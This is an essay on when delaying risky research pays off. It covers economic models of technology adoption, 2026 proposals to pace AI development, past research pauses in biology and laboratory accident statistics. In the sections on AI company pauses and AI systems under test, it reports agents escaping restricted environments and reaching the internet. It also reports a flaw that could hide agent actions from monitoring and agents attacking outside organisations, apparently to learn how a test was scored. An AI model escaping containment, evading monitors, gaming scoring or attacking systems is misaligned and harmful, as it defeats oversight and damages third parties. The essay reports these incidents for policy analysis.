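Delay is most valuable when people can learn from it and a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth $20 billion in total, $1 billion of them in the first year, but has a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm worth $150 billion. Adopting it at once has an expected value of $5 billion, so a government that had to decide today would go ahead. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is harmful, the government could give up the first year's $1 billion and adopt the technology only if it proved harmless. It would then have a 90% chance of gaining $19 billion, for an expected value of about $17 billion. If the government learned nothing in that year, waiting would cost it $1 billion and leave the risk unchanged.

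In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, an event they call a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors can go back to the old technology, but others are stuck. For example, schools might be unable to stop pupils using chatbots even after it became clear that pupils learned less with them.

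In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot go back. Each quiet year makes danger less likely. A planner who wants the best outcome for everyone should switch a sector to the new technology when

*N* − *O* > μλη · [ *O* / (ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*N* / (ρ − *g*ₙ) ]

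*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the gain from using the new one now. On the right, μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology produces its disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot go back. The brackets contain the loss over all future years to a sector that cannot go back, which is the old technology's output plus yearly damage of δ times *N*, partly offset by the new technology's output. The discount rate is ρ, and the old and new technologies grow at the rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ.

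With the values that Acemoglu and Lensman chose, including a 4% discount rate and 2% growth for the old technology, the formula gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should use it if it grows 2.6% a year | Sectors that should use it if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
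| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is very slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology should take almost 60 years to reach every sector, while the slower-growing one should take a little over 40.

The damage from a technology grows with its abilities. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Waiting loses much less value, because the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, and people can enjoy most of its benefits later.

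This result depends heavily on the chosen rates, however. The $500 is so large only because 3.8% is so close to 4%. At a discount rate of 6%, the same formula implies that the faster-growing technology should be in use in every sector after about 24 years and the slower-growing one after about 31, so the more powerful technology should spread sooner. Faster growth also justifies faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. The case for gradual adoption depends less on these assumptions than the case for delaying more powerful technologies longer.

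Private firms would adopt the technology faster than a planner acting for society would, because other people bear part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would have no reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology according to the harm it could do in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record elsewhere.

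### When people learn only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the danger becomes known over time even if nobody uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans assumes instead that harms become visible only through use, and that wider use makes them easier to notice, so people would learn nothing about them by waiting.

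Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 4 in each. If people could not learn whether it was harmful, it would not be worth using, because the expected damage of 1.2 per period is greater than the benefit. But full use in the first period would reveal whether the damage is real, and people could stop if it is. They would expect to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.7 in the second, so it is best to adopt the technology everywhere at once.

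If they can't stop, the same 30% chance makes it best not to adopt the technology at all. At a 20% chance, with second-period results discounted by a tenth, about 69% of the economy should adopt it at first, and the rest should follow if no harm appears.

The argument for delaying discovery is strongest when a harm is irreversible and researchers can investigate it safely beforehand. Nobody should learn about an engineered virus by releasing it, for example. The argument is weaker when harms appear only with wide use, as with the many side effects of drugs that doctors discover only after millions of people have taken them.

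Neither model is really about discovery. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at the same speed no matter how few sectors use it, so their argument supports introducing the technology slowly, not slowing research. The argument extends to research only when the discovery is the irreversible step, as it was with fission, or when the technology is dangerous inside the laboratory. People who want to slow AI research say that both conditions now apply to AI.

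### The calls to slow AI in 2026

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about how to prevent such behaviour.

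Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, changed his mind in September 2026 for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

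He now thinks researchers have plenty to study. He writes that if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, work on making them behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. His view combines the two economic models. As Gans assumes, somebody had to build today's systems before anyone could learn from them, but researchers can now learn more in the laboratory while the systems' abilities advance more slowly. But nobody has measured how much risk a year of such work would remove.

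"Pacing", as he uses the word, doesn't mean halting. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
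- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

The call came from AI employees as well as executives. The employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei's essay links to.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026), Elon Musk also endorsed it but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers but would do nothing about a system that is dangerous while its developers are still testing it, or that they use to build the next one.

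*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law with five elements, including compulsory risk assessments and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The law would bar a company from using a leading model to improve the abilities of future models for 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days as an experiment.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI is six generations of models away from critical abilities. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to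 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei said would help, though the real delay would be shorter because companies could keep working with their older models.

### What delay costs

Amodei also argues against delay, citing his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. Nielsen tells a similar story about the physicist John Wheeler, whose brother died fighting in Italy in 1944. Wheeler regretted that he and his colleagues had not built the atomic bomb sooner, because he thought it would have saved his brother's life.

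In a 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, 62 million people would die during a year's delay, although only the deaths that AI would have prevented count against delaying. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that surgeons need their patients' consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, but doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban.

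A second drawback is that careful developers may lose their lead to careless ones. Suppose a careful company would build a dangerous system with a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a pause would cut that to 3%. A careless rival's system would have a 15% chance. If the pause gives the rival a 30% chance of finishing first, the overall risk rises to 6.6%. The pause reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of overtaking is below about 17%.

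This is why Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks the American lead is large enough to make this objection manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, because the answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition is about China.

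Restricting a rival while asking it to cooperate is also difficult. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), notes that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins."

Finally, delay may only move a danger to a later date, as in Jones's comparison of discovery to Russian roulette. Delay lowers the total risk only if it changes something, such as the safeguards, the knowledge of the people doing the work or the number of people who want to do it. Earlier pauses offer some evidence about when that happens.

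### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

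Berg later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few experiments remained prohibited. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed them within a few years, as experience and further experiments suggested that the danger was much smaller than people had feared.

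This is the best example of a pause that gained useful knowledge and did little to hold back research. The delay was short, scientists used it to design precautions, and the field went on to produce human insulin by 1982. But the danger turned out to be small, so the episode does not show that the rules would have contained a large one.

Pressure on the rules grew as soon as there was money to be made. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe. The Asilomar meeting also left biological weapons off its agenda. The Soviet Union was then building a large secret programme to make them, and its scientists used the new techniques regardless of what had been agreed at Asilomar.

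### Gain-of-function research

In 2011, two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments and the public discussed it. The researchers ended the pause after a year, once several governments had rules in place, although the United States was still writing its own.

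In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects. The NIH later exempted ten, partly because scientists argued that they needed the work to prepare for natural outbreaks. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a panel to review proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The panel examined only a handful of projects.

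During those three years, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and held public meetings. It produced a review procedure, but virologists and their critics still disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were and whether they had ever helped to prevent a pandemic.

A stricter American policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his administration had written a replacement policy, and ended such funding in countries such as China and Iran. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, and many researchers complained that they could not tell which experiments the order covered. The administration missed its early September 2025 deadline for the new policy.

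Funding pauses are easy to impose because a single government can do it in a day, but they bind only people who need that government's money. The 2014 pause did not apply to privately funded laboratories or to other countries, and nobody has shown that it reduced the amount of the research it covered worldwide.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it.

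In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about the danger of mirror bacteria, and published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. They asked researchers not to create the bacteria and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed that the danger was not serious. They thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade. Several of them had experience in the field, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project after talking to experts in immunology and ecology.

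Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025. Most participants in these discussions agree that nobody should build the bacterium, but they disagree about how early the research leading to it should stop. Mirror proteins could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble these proteins, would make them much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Chemists who make mirror molecules, such as Ting Zhu in Hangzhou, do not want a warning about bacteria to end their research.

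So far, nobody is known to have resumed work on a complete mirror bacterium. This is only weak evidence that the warning worked, because nobody could have finished one in the two years since. But unlike in the other cases here, the warning came before there were companies, careers or national programmes to defend.

### The AI companies' pauses

The pauses at AI companies in 2026 were much shorter. OpenAI paused only after the July attack, when it stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August. It also delayed its largest planned run until August 28.

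In September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reports that during the pause the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they did so through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1.

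Outsiders could confirm only part of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

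Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow a specific incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company promised to wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Earlier in November, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

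*Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one. It also notes that the company released new versions of its models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. But the delay had already appeared in the documents Anthropic filed for its share sale in October, where a false statement could have had legal consequences, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

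These pauses seem to have been worthwhile as security measures, since they uncovered real flaws, but they did very little to slow AI. They lasted eleven days and six weeks, compared with the year or two that Amodei wants, and each company decided for itself when to end its pause. Embedded evaluators might eventually provide an independent check, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect commercial secrets.

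### When restraint holds

| | Who could break the restraint | Would others notice? | Commercial value at the time | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A limited number of laboratories | Probably, since most scientists wanted to publish | Small but rising | Wide support for a short pause |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Laboratories with other sources of money | Easily for US grants, less so elsewhere | Small | Sharp disagreement |
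| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Probably, while the work needs years and many specialists | Small for bacteria, larger for mirror molecules | Wide, except about where to stop |
| AI training, 2026 | A few leading companies, with others behind them | Hardly, without inspectors | Enormous | Wide among company leaders, little among governments |

Commercial value seems to matter more than the number of people involved in determining whether discovery can be slowed, though four cases with overlapping differences cannot prove this. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI systems, probably fewer than the laboratories that could have joined DNA molecules in 1974. But an AI company that waits seven months could lose customers, investors and staff to a rival, while a biologist who waited that long risked little more than losing credit for making a discovery first.

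Agreement about the danger makes researchers more likely to accept a pause, but they don't have to agree completely. Berg's colleagues disagreed about how likely an accident was but still accepted a pause because it was brief and covered only certain experiments. Researchers resisted the gain-of-function restrictions more strongly when the duration or scope was unclear.

Agreement alone is also not enough, because one person can break it. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until scientists had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad consensus. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and so far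 there has been no rush to repeat it. The harm in this case was limited to a few children, but a single breach involving a pathogen that could spread worldwide could be catastrophic.

Secret work is even harder to restrain, and a halt in publication can reveal it. American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, after Szilard's first attempt to halt publication had failed. Two years later, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer contained anything on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build one.

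### Do discoveries come when they are due?

The most general objection to restraint is technological determinism, the view that discoveries happen at about the same time whatever anyone decides. There is real evidence for it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their claims to the telephone on the same day in 1876. It seems that once the necessary ideas and tools exist, several people will find the next step, so if one of them abstains, another will soon find it.

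Nielsen grants that this may be nearly true of early technologies, even down to their timing. He thinks it is almost certainly false of more advanced ones, because most possible technologies will never be invented. He doubts that people must eventually draw a black ball for the same reason. Proteins are an example. With 20 standard amino acids, there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of 100. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so most possible proteins will never exist.

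The list of simultaneous discoveries is also biased, because it contains only things that somebody found. Nobody can compile a list of inventions that were within reach but everyone overlooked.

But Nielsen's argument is weaker than it might seem, because inventors do not pick at random from all possible technologies. They look where there is profit, military advantage or an interesting problem, so they often look in the same places. Although almost all possible machines will never exist, dangerous ones may still be built if they are also useful. More capable AI is useful to nearly everybody, and several companies would probably reach any given level of capability within a year or two of each other.

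Mirror bacteria fit Nielsen's view much better. Nobody will make one by accident, the way Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission while looking for something else. It would take many years of deliberate work, and few people would have a reason to pay for it once they had mirror drugs by other means, so the technology could plausibly remain uninvented for a very long time. The main threat to this is that AI may greatly reduce the work required. The project is easy to discourage while it needs a decade and a large team, but it would not be if it needed only a few months and an automated laboratory.

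Determinism also matters less to someone who wants only a short delay. If another laboratory would make the same discovery three years later, holding back delays it by three years, which may be enough time to develop a vaccine or train inspectors. A determinist can still fairly say that restraint by one group rarely prevents a discovery for good.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, seems to have understood this. He left in 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not building a bomb, and according to Nielsen he knew that leaving would not affect whether the Allies built or used one. In the 1950s he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to control nuclear weapons. Nielsen credits those meetings with helping make the later nuclear treaties possible.

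## How often research itself causes a disaster

The case for slowing a field depends partly on how often the research itself goes badly wrong. Researchers can count laboratory infections because they are common, but they can only calculate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Two calculations from nuclear weapons research, one wrong and one right, give some idea of how reliable such calculations are.

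### Castle Bravo and the atmosphere

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but got 15 million. They knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would feed the explosion, but assumed that the lithium-7, which made up more than half of the fuel's lithium, would be practically inert. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

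Los Alamos physicists had got a far more important calculation right. Before the first atomic test, there was concern that the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat would spread the reaction around the world. The physicists calculated that burning air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

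One success and one failure are too few to estimate an error rate. The atmosphere calculation also had a safety margin that the Castle Bravo estimate lacked, because the physicists had used pessimistic assumptions. But the designers of Castle Bravo were experts who knew the stakes, and they were still wrong because of an assumption about a single ingredient. A similar mistake about the atmosphere would have been what Bostrom calls a type 0 vulnerability, a hidden accident.

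### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to illustrate a general problem. A safety calculation gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The chance that people actually face is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) · P(not *A*)

where *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound. The second half of the formula is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is.

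Suppose a calculation puts the risk of an experiment at one in a billion. If one such argument in 1,000 is flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the true risk is just over one in a million. It would still be about one in a million if the calculation had given one in a trillion, so past a certain point a smaller calculated risk is no more reassuring.

Some published and spoken estimates are well past that point. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. This number cannot describe the real risk, because nobody can be that sure an argument in physics is correct.

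Serious errors in scientific papers are not especially rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but they also give an example from that field. In 1999, physicists calculated that an accelerator on Long Island had less than a 2-in-a-billion chance per year of making dangerous strange matter. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated annual risk.

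When the accelerator had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case gave too much weight to the Earth's survival as evidence. Their corrected estimate of the risk of disaster was less than one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion was probably still right.

The formula's weak point is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is when an argument for safety fails. A bad proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If the chance of disaster when the argument fails is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total risk in the first example falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this chance is the hardest quantity to estimate, but they argue that when the whole Earth is at stake, the people who want to run the experiment should give reasons for thinking it is small.

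They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety calculations at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in 10 million.

A second, independent argument for safety is more reassuring than a lower risk estimate from a single argument. In 2008 Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings argued that any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. They added that if black holes did not evaporate and could grow quickly, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

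### What has escaped from laboratories

Unlike runaway black holes, escaped germs have left a record. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported escapes between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to infections in the wider community and 29 to deaths. Six of the best-studied cases show how much they vary:

| Case | Where it started | Known harm |
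|---|---|---|
| Polio, United States, 1955 | A vaccine manufacturer | 164 people severely paralysed, 10 deaths |
| Influenza, 1977 | Probably vaccine research in China or the Soviet Union | A worldwide epidemic, with widely varying estimates of deaths |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | A Soviet weapons plant | At least 66 deaths |
| SARS, 2003–04 | Research laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing | 13 infections, 1 death |
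| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, 2007 | A British research and vaccine site | 1,578 animals culled, losses of about £200 million |
| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, 2019 | A Chinese vaccine factory | More than 10,000 infections, no reported deaths |

Only the influenza of 1977 spread around the world. It belonged to a family of viruses that had disappeared from humans 20 years earlier, and it closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, so somebody had almost certainly kept this one in a freezer. It mainly infected people under 21, who had never been exposed to that family of viruses. Dhawan and colleagues attribute the outbreak to an accident during vaccine research. Others point out that researchers were then testing live influenza strains on people, so the virus may have spread from a trial rather than a laboratory.

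Six laboratory workers at three institutions caught SARS within nine months. A student in Singapore was working on West Nile virus and did not know that his samples also contained SARS. A researcher in Taiwan hurriedly cleaned up leaking waste before flying to a conference. In Beijing, four people at one institute caught the virus. One of them did not work with SARS, and nobody knows exactly how she caught it. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The authorities stopped the outbreak by quarantining hundreds of people.

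At Pirbright, the virus leaked from a damaged drain that carried waste from a vaccine plant, and construction vehicles probably took contaminated mud to nearby farms. Staff had known about the damage for a long time.

Four of the six cases began in factories or at a site that made vaccine in bulk, where workers handled far more of the germ than an experiment needs. Research therefore seems to have caused fewer of the largest known outbreaks than manufacturing, although the 1977 epidemic may be an important exception.

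The World Health Organization's advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation for covid-19. According to Dhawan and colleagues, however, the group cannot rule out a laboratory accident without information it has requested. American intelligence agencies disagree with one another about the pandemic's origin.

### Accident rates and missing reports

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of accidents and the amount of work done, and both are poorly known. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists public reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes. Mistakes in procedure caused 69% of the infections. The United States accounted for 238 of the 309, China for 11 and all of Africa for five. These differences probably reflect reporting more than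 safety.

A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found many more infections, counting 712 between 2000 and 2024, at least 276 of them in research laboratories. Three additional years can hardly explain the increase, so the later review must have included cases that the earlier one missed or left out. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023) notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and concludes that the published cases greatly understate the problem.

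American laboratories that handle germs and toxins on a government list of dangerous agents must report accidents, so their figures are the most useful. They reported 639 possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected people died or passed the disease on.

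An escaped pathogen also has to spread before it causes a disaster. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated what would happen if a laboratory worker caught a virus like the original strain of covid-19. Without routine testing, 42% of such infections led to outbreaks of at least 50 people. Testing all staff weekly cut this to between 20% and 30%, depending on how good the tests were and how quickly infected workers isolated. The simulation ignored false alarms, which would make testing more troublesome in practice. High-security laboratories do not routinely use weekly tests, even though the tests cost little compared with the laboratories themselves.

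### Two estimates for the same research

The widest disagreement is over experiments that make viruses more transmissible, such as the 2011 work on H5N1 bird flu in ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used past accidents to estimate the risk. They counted four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at American laboratories of biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

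They then estimated that an infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. If 14 laboratories did such work for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 1.4% and 13%.

Past influenza pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected, and estimated between 2 million and 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs imply about 17 million for the lower figure. They expected each laboratory-year to cause an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths.

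Ron Fouchier, who led the ferret experiments in Rotterdam, replied that his laboratory could expect to cause an infection that spread further less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same American accident reports. His estimate is about 40 million times lower than the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, for these reasons:

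| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, and only ten people have access to his laboratory | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, extra training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination and antiviral drugs prevent infections | 14 |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 |
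| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 |

The first three changes make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make an infection 20,000 times less likely to spread. Fouchier acknowledges that the tenfold reduction for cabinets and training is an assumption.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, dispute nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. When an event has not happened in a given number of trials, a common statistical rule puts its highest plausible rate at three divided by that number. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, close to their original estimate of 0.2%. They add that many of the workers in the American data already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier counts those benefits twice. From clinical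 studies, they estimate that vaccines and drugs make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

Their most important objection is that one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. Fouchier multiplies the effects of the safeguards together, which assumes that they fail independently. In three incidents that became public in 2014, staff of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention moved samples containing anthrax, Ebola or bird flu out of secure laboratories because they thought the samples were harmless. Quarantine, vaccination and airtight cabinets in the first laboratory do not protect someone who opens the sample in another. The SARS infections in Singapore and Beijing also involved people who did not know they were near the virus.

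The formula from *Probing the Improbable* leads to a similar criticism. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is badly wrong, and that the annual risk would then be 0.1%. The overall risk would be about one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times his estimate. But that is 1,000 times lower than the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, so rejecting Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years does not show that their range is right.

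Their estimate is based on only four infections, and the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels. They also agree that Rotterdam's precautions should be taken into account. The risk there was probably lower than at an average laboratory, but nobody has the data to show by how much.

The argument about ferrets affects the benefits of the research as well as its risks. If viruses that spread among ferrets are much weaker in people, the experiments would be safer than Fouchier suggested when he called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." But the mutations they identify would also be less useful as warnings of a human pandemic. Fouchier replies that scientists can still learn from ferrets how viruses travel through the air, which is true but a smaller benefit than predicting the next pandemic.

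A later, more detailed study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific gave intermediate figures. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it estimated that all American research of this kind had a 0.002–0.1% chance per year of accidentally causing a pandemic. If a quarter of the work takes place in the United States, the worldwide risk is between 0.008% and 0.4% a year, or one pandemic every 250 to 12,500 years. Natural influenza pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, as Fouchier points out, but an enhanced virus might kill many more people than most natural ones.

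### AI systems under test

AI research has also begun to cause accidents outside the laboratory. From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

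On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency.

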